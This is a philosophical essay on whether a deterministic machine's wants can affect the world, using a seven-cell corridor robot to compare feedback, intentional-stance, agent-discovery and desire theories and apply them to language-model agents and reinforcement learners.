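# Whether a machine's wants can have effects in the world without free will

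## The question and the terms it needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls free will a "significant kind of control over one's actions". It requires at least the capacity to choose among alternatives and to control what one does, and philosophers disagree about whether it requires anything more. They have argued for some two thousand years about whether people have free will, and about whether anyone could have it if earlier events fix all later ones. Few people dispute that earlier events fix what a computer does, since a program does what its code and inputs determine. Some people conclude from this that a program cannot really want anything, or that its wants could make no difference to what happens.

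There is a large literature on whether AI systems are safe, ethical or conscious, but the philosopher List (2025) observes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that there is very little on whether they could have free will. Whether their wants have effects is a different question, and it has some practical importance. If a machine's wants have no effects, people trying to predict what it will do don't need to find out what it wants.

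A want here is an internal state that represents an outcome to bring about, or ranks outcomes, and helps select actions. Philosophers more often say "desire", and List defines desires in nearly the same way, as representations of a target state or rankings of such states. Something can have a want in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

### The argument

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

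1. A want affects what happens only if its owner could have acted otherwise.
2. A deterministic machine could never have acted otherwise.
3. So the wants of a deterministic machine affect nothing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If the conclusion is true, a deterministic machine has no wants at all, because a want, by definition, helps select actions, and a state that affects nothing can't do that. This is probably why people express the same line of thought both as "it can't really want anything" and as "its wants make no difference".

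Premise 2 is the familiar one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expected to meet it as soon as he began discussing how to build a friendly AI. In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), he imagines an objector who protests that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did.

Determinism may give every choice an earlier sufficient cause, but a choice that has a cause can still have effects. Premise 1 draws on an old picture in which our choices make no difference. The eighteenth-century materialist Baron d'Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer whom a current carries along whether or not he consents to go with it. If determinism were like that, the swimmer's wants would have no effect on where he went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), which quotes the passage, describes the thought that our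 choices make no difference as a common first response to determinism, and adds that people on both sides of the free-will debate widely agree that it is a mistake.

The argument about machines resembles a better-known one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) calls the Classical Incompatibilist Argument: if someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise; if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she does; therefore, if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. The argument about machines keeps the claim that determinism rules out doing otherwise, but replaces free will with the effects of wants. This is a substantial change, because someone can hold that free will needs open alternatives and see no reason why an effect should need them. For example, a spark in a room full of gas causes an explosion even if, given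 the spark and the gas, nothing else could have happened.

So a defender of premise 1 needs to explain why wants are unlike sparks. The most promising explanation is probably that a want is supposed to settle which of several things its owner does, and if only one thing can happen, there is nothing to settle. The strength of this explanation depends heavily on what "can" means.

The premises apply equally to people in a deterministic world, so they also imply that thirst never makes anyone in such a world drink. Someone might reply that human brains aren't deterministic, but then whether thirst makes people drink would depend on an unsettled question in physics, which is hard to believe.

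One could accept that machines pursue goals but deny that they need wants to do so. List discusses a chess computer that considers every legal move and picks the one that its objective function (a formula that scores positions) rates best. This sounds like wanting and choosing, but the computer can also be described, without mentioning choice or an agent, as a device that maps each configuration of the board to exactly one next configuration. List thinks this simpler description is good enough for chess computers and thermostats, and he would attribute free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent explains it clearly better. He adds in a footnote that if we need the objective function to write down the mapping, we may not have eliminated choice after all. List is writing about free will, but the worry that a simpler description is enough also applies to wants. Showing that a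 machine's inner states have effects wouldn't answer it, since a critic can accept the effects and still say that "want" is the wrong word for their cause.

### The corridor robot

Both doubts are easier to examine on a machine small enough to work through by hand. The example used here is a robot in a corridor of seven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 6. The robot starts in cell 3. Its memory has a slot, called a register, that holds the number of the goal cell, which is always 0 or 6.

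At each step the program computes how far the robot would be from the goal after moving one cell left, moving one cell right, or staying put. Then it carries out whichever has the smallest result. In symbols, with the robot in cell *c* and the number *g* in the register, the program picks the move *a* (−1, +1 or 0) that makes |*g* − (*c* + *a*)| smallest. At the ends of the corridor it leaves out the move that would hit the wall. No two moves ever tie for the smallest distance. This is the whole run with 6 in the register:

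| Robot in cell | Distance after left | Distance after right | Distance after staying | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | right |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 6 | 1 | wall | 0 | stay |

When the register holds 0, the first three distances are 2, 4 and 3, so the robot goes left and is in cell 0 after three moves.

Two numbers, the cell and the register, describe the robot completely. There are fourteen possible states, and the program sends each to exactly one next state. An engineer could replace the distance calculation with a fourteen-row table, and the robot would move in exactly the same way. This is a small version of List's chess example. The point in his footnote also applies, because the table still needs a column for the register's contents.

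On the definition above, the robot's register is at least a candidate for a want to be in cell 6, because it represents that outcome and helps select the moves. Many people will find that silly, and perhaps they are right. But we know the whole mechanism in this example, so any disagreement has to be about the words "want", "could" and "cause".

### Determinism and the positions on free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way they go from then on. For a machine, the code plays the role of natural law, so the machine's complete state at one time, together with the code, fixes every later state. The complete state has to include any input from outside. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman stays out longer one evening to look at a bright star. The state of the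 solar system a month earlier didn't fix that she would, because the starlight hadn't arrived yet. Similarly, the contents of a chatbot's memory don't fix its replies without the text users type. Physicists and philosophers still disagree about whether the universe is deterministic. Premise 2 doesn't depend on the answer, because engineers build chips so that small physical disturbances almost never change a result. A program can therefore be deterministic for all practical purposes even if the universe isn't.

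People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. With 6 in the register, the robot is determined to reach cell 6, but if someone changed the register to 0 before the first step, it would end up at the other end of the corridor. Holbach's swimmer illustrates fatalism, and premise 1 plausibly gets much of its appeal from this confusion. Determinism also doesn't imply predictability. Some deterministic systems are so sensitive to tiny differences in their starting state that no finite observer could work out their future, so when a large AI model surprises its makers, that is no evidence that it isn't deterministic.

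Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, whether or not ours is one. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free if he finds "no stop" in doing what he has the will to do. On this view, an external obstacle such as a locked door takes away freedom, but the fact that the will has causes does not. Later compatibilists disagree about how to answer the Classical Incompatibilist Argument. Some hold that people in a deterministic world can still do otherwise, in the relevant sense of "can". Others give up that claim and hold that free will, or at least moral responsibility, never required the ability to do otherwise, so they can accept premise 2.

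Incompatibilists deny that any deterministic world contains free will. Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, while hard determinists think that determinism is true and that people therefore lack free will. Most incompatibilist arguments start either from the idea that determinism leaves only one thing an agent can do, or from the idea that a free agent must be the ultimate source of her actions, which she can't be if their sufficient causes were in place before her birth. Incompatibilists who argue from the lack of alternatives accept something like premise 2, but they don't need premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may concede that people in a deterministic world make choices, at least as a dog or a young child does, and that those choices have effects. They deny that this is enough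 for free will.

A free-will sceptic holds that nobody has the free will that would make praise and blame deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) ties the view to "basic desert", which means deserving praise or blame just for doing something while knowing it was right or wrong, regardless of any good the praise or blame might do. Hard determinists are sceptics of this sort, but few philosophers defend hard determinism today. Most sceptics now think that nobody has basic desert whether or not determinism is true, because people don't ultimately control what makes them act, and chance wouldn't give them that control. List describes sceptics as saying that a supposedly free choice is no more under our control than a reflex. Taken literally, that comes close to saying that wants do nothing, since a knee jerks whatever its owner wants.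 But many sceptics also say that society may go on imposing sanctions to deter crime, and deterrence only works if wanting to stay out of prison changes what people do. These sceptics should therefore reject premise 1.

Compatibilism is the majority view among academic philosophers. PhilPapers' *Free will*, a results page from a 2020 survey of the profession, reports that 59.16% of 1,758 respondents accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.83% towards libertarianism and 11.21% towards there being no free will. In a group of departments chosen to match an earlier survey, support for compatibilism rose from 59.08% in 2009 to 62.81% in 2020. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the 2020 survey, so the decimals are unreliable. There seems to be no newer survey.

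The 59% includes both compatibilists who think determined agents can do otherwise and those who think free will doesn't require that ability, so it also shouldn't be read as a vote against premise 2. The survey has no bearing on premise 1, because its question was about free will, not about whether wants have effects.

### Language-model agents

The AI systems that now prompt the question are mostly language-model agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model receives a text describing the task and what has happened so far, it produces more text, and the program carries out any commands in that text. At this level the agent resembles the robot. It takes in a description of the situation and produces an action, and the code, the model's learned numbers and the inputs together determine that action.

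There are three differences that matter here. One is that the output passes through a lottery of sorts. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program then draws one with the help of pseudo-random numbers. These look random, but a deterministic procedure generates them from a starting number, the seed, so if the seed, the text and the arithmetic are all the same, the output is the same as well. (If the seed comes from some physical source of noise, it is one more input.)

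Another difference is that the goal comes partly from the prompt, where a user may have typed "book the cheapest flight", and partly from training, which gives a model tendencies that nobody typed in.

Anyone who opens up the corridor robot can read the 6 in its labelled register. A language model has no such register, only billions of numbers, none of them marked as a goal, so learning whether anything among them serves the same function requires experiments.

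## Goal-directed behaviour defined without wants

There is a long tradition of defining goals by observable behaviour, which people can study even when they can't find a labelled register inside a machine. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave this approach its modern form. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

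### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to describe machines and animals in the same terms, so they left out internal structure. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully by this definition. A clock does not, because its hands don't tend towards any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose.

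The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls its behaviour. If it steers by the noise of a ship and the noise comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the noise comes from straight ahead. If the ship changes course, the correction starts again. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological", which traditionally means "explained by an end or purpose", for behaviour of this kind. They note that a machine that overcorrects swings further and further to each side until it misses. A patient with a damaged cerebellum does something very similar when lifting a glass of water, with swings that grow as the glass gets near the mouth.

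Teleology had a bad reputation at the time, partly because people took it to mean that a later event, the goal, causes an earlier one. In the torpedo, however, the present error turns the rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that teleology is not opposed to determinism, and this seems clearly right, since a torpedo can obey physical law at every moment while seeking a ship.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the definitions were too broad. By these definitions, a motionless object shows "behaviour" whenever things around it move. The definition of purpose is similarly broad. A clockwork car that runs until it hits a wall supplies its own energy and ends in a definite position relative to the wall, so an observer could interpret the wall as its goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without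 tacitly bringing in human purposes.

Requiring feedback excludes the clockwork car, because nothing in it responds to its distance from the wall. But this makes it hard to study behaviour alone, since finding out whether an error controls a machine usually means opening the machine up or interfering with it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that their critic accepted hardly anything in the essay. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics mostly attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", and that both sides largely took feedback itself for granted. Taylor later gave his own account, on which purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps tacit, that the behaviour will bring it about. Most later definitions try to do without wants.

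### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers looked for two signs of a goal: persistence, the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same outcome from different starting points. Behaviour that has both is goal-directed in this sense.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) turned the two signs into measurements. For persistence, they measure how much more often than chance a thing moves towards the goal after being disturbed. For plasticity, they compare the length of its path with that of a perfectly goal-directed thing starting from the same distance. They tried these measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following a heat gradient, and found that the two properties come in degrees and are partly independent.

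The corridor robot gets perfect scores. With 6 in the register, it moves right from each of the other cells, whereas a robot that chose at random among left, right and staying put would move right about a third of the time. From *n* cells away it takes exactly *n* moves. If someone carries it back to cell 1, it reads the new cell number off the floor and sets out again. A robot that only replayed "right, right, right" from there would stop in cell 4.

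A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling also fits the definition well. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating comes on. The room returns to 20 degrees whether it starts cold or hot.

Unfortunately, a ball in a bowl also passes these tests. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and comes back when someone pushes it away. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out that almost anything that settles into an equilibrium passes them, including a pendulum coming to rest. Beckner (1967), in *Teleology*, notes that a river gets round every obstacle on its way to the sea, but nobody thinks the sea is its goal.

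One way to exclude these cases is to look at how a system's parts are related. Beckner describes a proposal by George Sommerhoff, who considered a device that keeps pointing at a moving target. The target's position and the device's direction are independent, in that the device could in principle point anywhere wherever the target is. But the target's earlier position helps determine where the device points now, in a way that keeps it on target. A river fails this test because its direction of flow isn't independent of the shape of the land. The ball seems to fail for the same reason, as the slope under it fixes which way it rolls. The thermostat and the robot pass because a heater could be on at any temperature, and the robot's wheels could turn either way in any cell, until someone connects the heater to a thermometer and the wheels to a program.

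Bedau is pessimistic about repairs of this general kind. He examines a series of them, mostly drawn from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, and finds a problem with each:

- Suppose that at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. Then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes the length of the band.
- Suppose instead that two independent forces must push the system back towards its goal. Then a steel pendulum qualifies once someone puts a magnet under it.
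- Nagel's last version required the system's own structure, rather than laws of nature alone, to balance disturbances with corrections. A steam engine stops regulating its speed when someone disconnects the governor, which fits. But a marble also stops returning to the bottom when someone shatters the bowl.

Bedau thinks the mistake is to define goals without reference to value. Including value in the definition may be right for woodpeckers hunting for grubs, but it would probably exclude the corridor robot, which gets no benefit from being in cell 6.

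The exact cut-off for goal-directed behaviour may not matter much. Lee and McShea decline to set one, and McShea and Babcock question the whole division between systems that can seek or prefer things and systems that can't. The ball shows that persistence and plasticity don't require a want, because no state of the ball represents the bottom of the bowl.

Behaviour can also fail to reveal a goal. The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that feedback definitions don't account for people searching for things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail, because a nonexistent object can't send signals. The robot can face a milder version of this problem. If someone built a wall in front of cell 6, the robot would go to cell 5 and stay there. It would then behave exactly like a robot aiming for cell 5, and an observer could tell them apart only by reading the register.

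### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to treat something as having goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do what would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. People do this when they play against a chess computer. They can't follow its millions of calculations, but they can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

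Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and wants, then it really does have them. It needn't contain a separate item for each belief or want.

The usual complaint is that this makes a system's goals depend on who is observing it. We could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, for example. Dennett replied that this description gives us no new predictions. Bedau objects to a related view, on which a system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in the state it tends towards. If that were true, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, and undiscovered animals would have no goals. He adds that caring about the marble doesn't give it a goal.

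These objections work against the view that our interest creates goals, but less well against Dennett, who thought that patterns in behaviour are there whether or not anyone uses them. He imagined Martians who could predict the motion of every particle on Wall Street. He argued that they would still miss something if they couldn't see that many different sequences of physical events would have led to the same order for shares. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (2026) defends the more cautious view that talk of goals is a useful shorthand for mechanisms, or a useful source of hypotheses about them, even where physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything.

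How much the shorthand helps is something we can calculate. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it acts to achieve. An observer starts with a probability for each possible mapping and each possible goal, works out how likely the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent, and combines the results using Bayes' rule. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, the rule is

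P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

In a simplified version, an observer sees the corridor robot, with 6 in its register, go right from cells 3, 4 and 5 and stay in cell 6. Suppose the observer thinks a device is equally likely to have any table of moves. Three moves are possible in each of the first three cells and two in the last, so the probability that a device would behave this way is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54. If an agent is equally likely to be heading for any of the seven cells, the probability is 1/7, because only an agent heading for cell 6 would behave this way. The probability that the robot is an agent is then 54/61, or about 89%. Once the observer has seen what the robot does in all seven cells, the probability of its behaviour falls to 1/972 for a device but stays at 1/7 for an agent, so the probability that it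 is an agent rises above 99%. The agent hypothesis gains because one number, the goal cell, fixes all seven moves, while a table has to list them separately.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. "Always go right until you hit a wall" describes a device, and it is about as simple as "go to cell 6". If the observer had given that rule a starting probability of 1/7 among devices, the agent description would have had no advantage. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. It doesn't require the machine to have a want, since the goal is part of the observer's description and nothing inside the machine has to correspond to it.

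### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that language models' weakness at long projects, such as large pieces of engineering, and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He was replying to people who thought the lack of wants counted against researchers who had expected AI systems to pursue goals. Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This definition covers only the AI's behaviour, and he makes no claim about what goes on inside it.

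Soares argues that the world is large and full of surprises, so something will always go wrong in a long project. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would never finish. Anything that finishes reliably must therefore keep returning to its target. Soares thinks this is close to a tautology, and he allows that systems can show this behaviour to different degrees. A chess program already shows a little of it, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

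He also thinks a system's target needn't be the one it was trained towards. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and friends who admire them, and they later invented birth control.

Critics objected that being able to work out how to get something is different from pursuing it. A system that can tell you which action would best bring about X can often do the same for Y, and answering doesn't commit it to either. Soares had argued that nobody can fully plan a long project in advance, because the plan would have to cover every possible surprise. The critics replied that people can ask the system again after each surprise. In that arrangement, the system and the people who ask the questions and carry out the answers keep returning to the target only as a group. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological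 organization* contains a warning about the same mistake in biology, where people sometimes credit a part with a goal that belongs only to the larger whole.

Suppose someone removes the corridor robot's motors and has it print each move, while a person pushes it along. The pair will reach cell 6 as reliably as before, as long as the person follows the printed moves. The modified robot is only an adviser, because no part of it carries out the moves it prints. It could print equally good directions to cell 0, but that doesn't distinguish it from the ordinary robot, which also goes to cell 0 when the register holds 0.

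Some critics also thought that Soares's argument conflated two senses of "want". If wanting X only means proposing good ways to get X when asked, people can change what a system wants by typing a different question. The usual worries about AI involve wants that people can't change or test so easily. Likewise, a chess program may plan its moves brilliantly but do nothing when its opponent tips the board over.

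By late 2026, language-model agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Tasks that long rarely go to plan. A library doesn't work as documented, or a fix in one place breaks something in another. Nobody steps in after each failure, so the agent has to find the cause and return to the program it was asked for. This is clearly goal-directed behaviour, and it arrived together with success at long tasks, as Soares expected. It also weakens the suggestion that people supply the persistence, at least for tasks of this kind. But it isn't strong evidence for anything beyond the near-tautology, because it's hard to imagine an agent finishing such a task without persistence.

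The critics are still right that success at a day-long task doesn't show that a model has any goal lasting longer than the task, because the same model will work just as hard towards a different outcome when given a new prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model's own tendencies also drive what it does. Some writers ask for more than persistence on a given task, and an agent can finish a day's programming without meeting their standard. In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), for example, a purposive artificial system must have goals that develop from within and must be able to revise them when necessary.

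### Agents as systems that would adapt

A different kind of test is to change what a system's actions do and see whether the system adjusts. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

They use causal diagrams with two layers. For the corridor robot, the lower layer could contain the command that the program sends to the motors and the cell where the robot ends up. The upper layer contains a mechanism for each of these variables, meaning whatever fixes how it depends on the others. The mechanism for the command is the robot's policy, and the mechanism for the next cell is the wiring between program and wheels. An experimenter changes the wiring, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow from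 wiring to policy if the policy changes as a result. (The register counts as part of the robot here, so changing its contents would change the robot rather than the effects of its commands.)

Suppose someone swaps two wires, so that the command "left" rolls the robot right and "right" rolls it left. With 6 in the register, the program still calculates that "right" leads from cell 3 to cell 4. It sends that command, but the robot rolls into cell 2 and repeats the mistake until it is stuck against the wall in cell 0. Its policy hasn't changed, so on this definition the robot is not an agent, despite its perfect scores for persistence and plasticity.

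The robot can instead have a trial period before it sets out from cell 3, in which it tries each command *a* once, records the resulting change of cell as *e*(*a*), and returns to its starting point. From then on it picks the command that makes |*g* − (*c* + *e*(*a*))| smallest. With the wires swapped, *e*(left) is +1 and *e*(right) is −1. In cell 3 the distances are then 2 for "left", 4 for "right" and 3 for staying put, so the robot sends "left" and rolls right.

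| Robot | Normal wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sends "right", ends in cell 6 | sends "right", ends in cell 0 |
| With trial period | sends "right", ends in cell 6 | sends "left", ends in cell 6 |

The robot with the trial period is an agent. Kenton and colleagues add a step to distinguish its goal from the means to it. If a lamp comes on whenever the robot is in cell 6, its goal could be to reach the cell or to light the lamp. To find out which, the experimenter disconnects the lamp and then swaps the wires. If the robot still adapts its commands to reach cell 6, the cell is a goal in its own right, because a robot whose only goal was to light the lamp would have no reason to adapt.

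Whether something counts as an agent also depends on how much one includes in the system. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it does count. They draw the same distinction for AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to what actions do but the finished policy generally doesn't.

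Language-model agents are harder to classify. The model's learned numbers stay fixed while it works, but it reads the results of its commands and can try another command if a familiar one stops working. Whether that is a change of policy depends on what we call the policy. The same is true of the robot with the trial period, whose program never changes, although the rule from cells to commands that it follows after the trials does.

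Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't mention an inner state that represents the outcome, so Taylor's account is the only one here that requires a want. Still, it's hard to see how anyone would build the adaptable robot without something like the register, because the robot has to keep the 6 stored while it revises its record of what the commands do. A long enough lookup table could produce the same responses, so even this test doesn't prove that a machine has a want.

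## What a want is, beyond the behaviour it explains

### A twin without a register

Suppose the corridor robot has a twin that looks up its moves in a table instead of using a register and calculating distances. The table has one entry for each of the seven cells: "right" for cells 0 to 5 and "stay" for cell 6. As long as the original robot's register holds 6, the two behave identically.

The original is easier to redirect than the twin. An engineer can send the original to cell 0 by changing one number. To send the twin there, she has to rewrite all seven entries in its table, and if she stops partway, the twin may never settle in one cell. For example, if she has only changed the entry for cell 4 to "left", a twin that starts in cell 3 will move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 until its battery runs out. Only seven of the 972 possible tables bring the twin to the same cell from every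 starting point and keep it there.

On the definition used here, the original has a want and the twin doesn't. We can work out from the table which cell the twin will stop in, but nothing inside the twin represents that cell or uses it to select a move.

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) contrasts ordinary chess programs, which look ahead, with Ken Thompson's programs for endgames of five or fewer pieces, which look up each move in a table. He defines a simple kind of free will and concludes that whether a system has it depends on the system's structure as well as its behaviour. I think the same is true of wants. A look-ahead program needs some way to rank the positions it might reach, and a programmer could make it play to lose by reversing the sign of its scores. An endgame table contains only the results of an earlier ranking, so making the program play to lose would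 mean computing a new table. *Agency as a functional kind*, a 2026 article in *Mind & Language*, goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency.

A behaviourist, who thinks that wants are just patterns in behaviour, can reply that nothing the robot encounters in the corridor changes its register. Changing the register is more like brain surgery, which would naturally differ between two robots that are built differently inside. If the original had a keypad for choosing the goal, it would behave differently from the twin, but an engineer could then make the twin match by giving it a keypad and a second table.

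This reply is correct about predicting the undisturbed machines. But a twin with a keypad has to remember which key someone pressed last, so it needs something very like the register. Tables also grow quickly as pieces are added. McCarthy wrote that direct lookup was infeasible beyond five pieces, and although tables now cover seven, a game starts with 32. So a machine that plays whole games of chess well is almost certainly not just looking up its moves. Behaviour is therefore good evidence about structure, but the two are not the same thing.

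### Three accounts of wanting

The most widely held theory of desire is a milder relative of behaviourism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). In its simplest form, the theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, so most defenders say instead that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This version has counterexamples too. A tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and the belief may make him so nervous that he serves that way. Some philosophers therefore add that a desire must be a state whose function is to bring about the outcome. A state could get this function from evolution, learning or design.

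The version that mentions beliefs may already exclude the seven-entry twin, because nothing in the twin represents where a move would lead. But someone who follows Dennett would probably treat both robots alike.

On the representational account, which is closest to the definition used here, a want is an inner item that stands for an outcome and has the right causal powers. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this account to language-model agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a memory made of English sentences, including sentences about its goals. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. The sentence about the party represented an outcome, and it helped cause these actions because the surrounding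 program fed it to the language model when the agent made its plans. If no program had read the sentence, it would have had no such effects and would not have been a want.

The reward-learning account, which Fred Dretske suggested and Timothy Schroeder developed, starts from how the brain learns. On Schroeder's version, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) illustrates this with a dancer called Louis. His partner moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile triggers a learning signal in his brain, which strengthens the link between her step and his. He counts as wanting people to smile at him because smiles have this effect on his learning.

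In support of this account, Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is a common cause of action, pleasure and some of desire's effects on attention. But the account has the hard-to-believe implication that a creature unable to move or feel anything could want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way.

Here is roughly what the three accounts imply:

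| | Thermostat | Chess program with a hand-written scoring formula | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | yes on the simplest version; doubtful if wanting requires beliefs | yes, it wants to win | yes, at least for the length of a task |
| Representation | yes, minimally: the setting stands for a temperature | yes, the formula ranks positions | yes for goals written in its text; for learned goals, experiments have to settle it |
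| Reward learning | no | no | depends on how developers trained it |

Many people find it silly to say that a thermostat wants something. A thermostat has one number and two possible actions, so crediting it with a want tells us almost nothing that its wiring diagram doesn't. Crediting a game-playing program with wants is more useful. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, asks whether a system has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires them to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably passes this test.

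### Why a reward is not yet a want

The entry for language-model agents under reward learning depends on how the model was trained, because developers use more than one method. In the basic stage, a model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program corrects it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this stage alone gives a model no goals. The model's outputs don't affect what it sees next, so it can't learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. In reinforcement learning, which developers often add afterwards, the model receives a numerical reward that depends on what its outputs bring about, and it can learn to give up reward now to get more later.

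It's tempting to conclude that a system trained in this way wants reward. The corridor shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's program with one that learns. For each cell and each move, the new program stores an estimate *Q* of the reward to come, starting at 0. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 6, which ends the run, and nothing otherwise. After each move, the program computes an error,

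*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

and adds it to the estimate for the move just made. Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for that move, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best move in the new cell, and γ is a discount on later rewards, say 0.9. (Real systems usually add only a fraction of the error.)

The first time the robot moves from cell 5 to cell 6, the error is 1 + 0 − 0, so the estimate for "right" in cell 5 becomes 1. The next time it moves from cell 4 to cell 5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0, so "right" in cell 4 gets 0.9. "Right" in cell 3 then gets 0.81. With enough practice, "right" has the highest estimate in every cell from 0 to 5.

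Now the engineer switches off both the learning and the reward. The robot still goes right, and would do so even if she offered a reward in cell 0 instead. We could say it wants reward and is wrong about where to find it, since its numbers began as estimates of reward. We could also say it wants to be in cell 6, or has only a habit of going right. The training fits all of these descriptions. If there had always been a lamp in cell 6, a robot with a camera might have learned to approach the lamp, and nobody would find out until someone moved the lamp.

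*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a reinforcement learner as an agent with desires and a demon that manipulates them. In this picture, the reward guides the demon. The agent may come to want the reward itself or something that accompanied it in training, and we have to look at the trained system to find out which.

Schroeder's account ties wants more closely to reward. Taken strictly, it has the odd implication that a system no longer wants anything once its learning is switched off, however hard it works towards an outcome. Butlin avoids this by holding that such a system keeps its goals because past learning still explains its outputs. But he denies that a system is an agent if it merely learned to copy a reinforcement learner's moves from a list of correct answers, even if it behaves in the same way.

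Butlin is explaining what makes a system's actions succeed or fail by its own standards, and history may well matter for that. I'm less convinced that it matters for wants. If the copy had the same internal states as the original, connected in the same way, any change to those states would alter its behaviour in the same way. Butlin accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't immediately be an agent, but the replica would presumably still drink if it was thirsty.

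In the later article *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) suggests that reinforcement learners that search ahead using a model of their environment, in particular, may act for reasons. This distinction depends on how a system selects its actions now, and it fits the contrast between look-ahead and tables better.

### Whether logic can end in a want

In *Machine wanting*, McShea (2013) argues that a machine of pure logic could never want anything, because wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not propositions, and so can't be the conclusion of a logical argument. In his web essay *Teleology*, he imagines a purely logical being charged by a bear. The being concludes that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it doesn't care. McShea follows David Hume, who held that reason alone never motivates anyone. If it is raining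 and someone is outside without shelter, it follows that she will get wet, but not that she should mind.

This is partly right. The program did not derive the 6 in the corridor robot's register from other facts. Without the register, it could still work out that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, but however many facts it derived about the corridor, none would favour one move over another.

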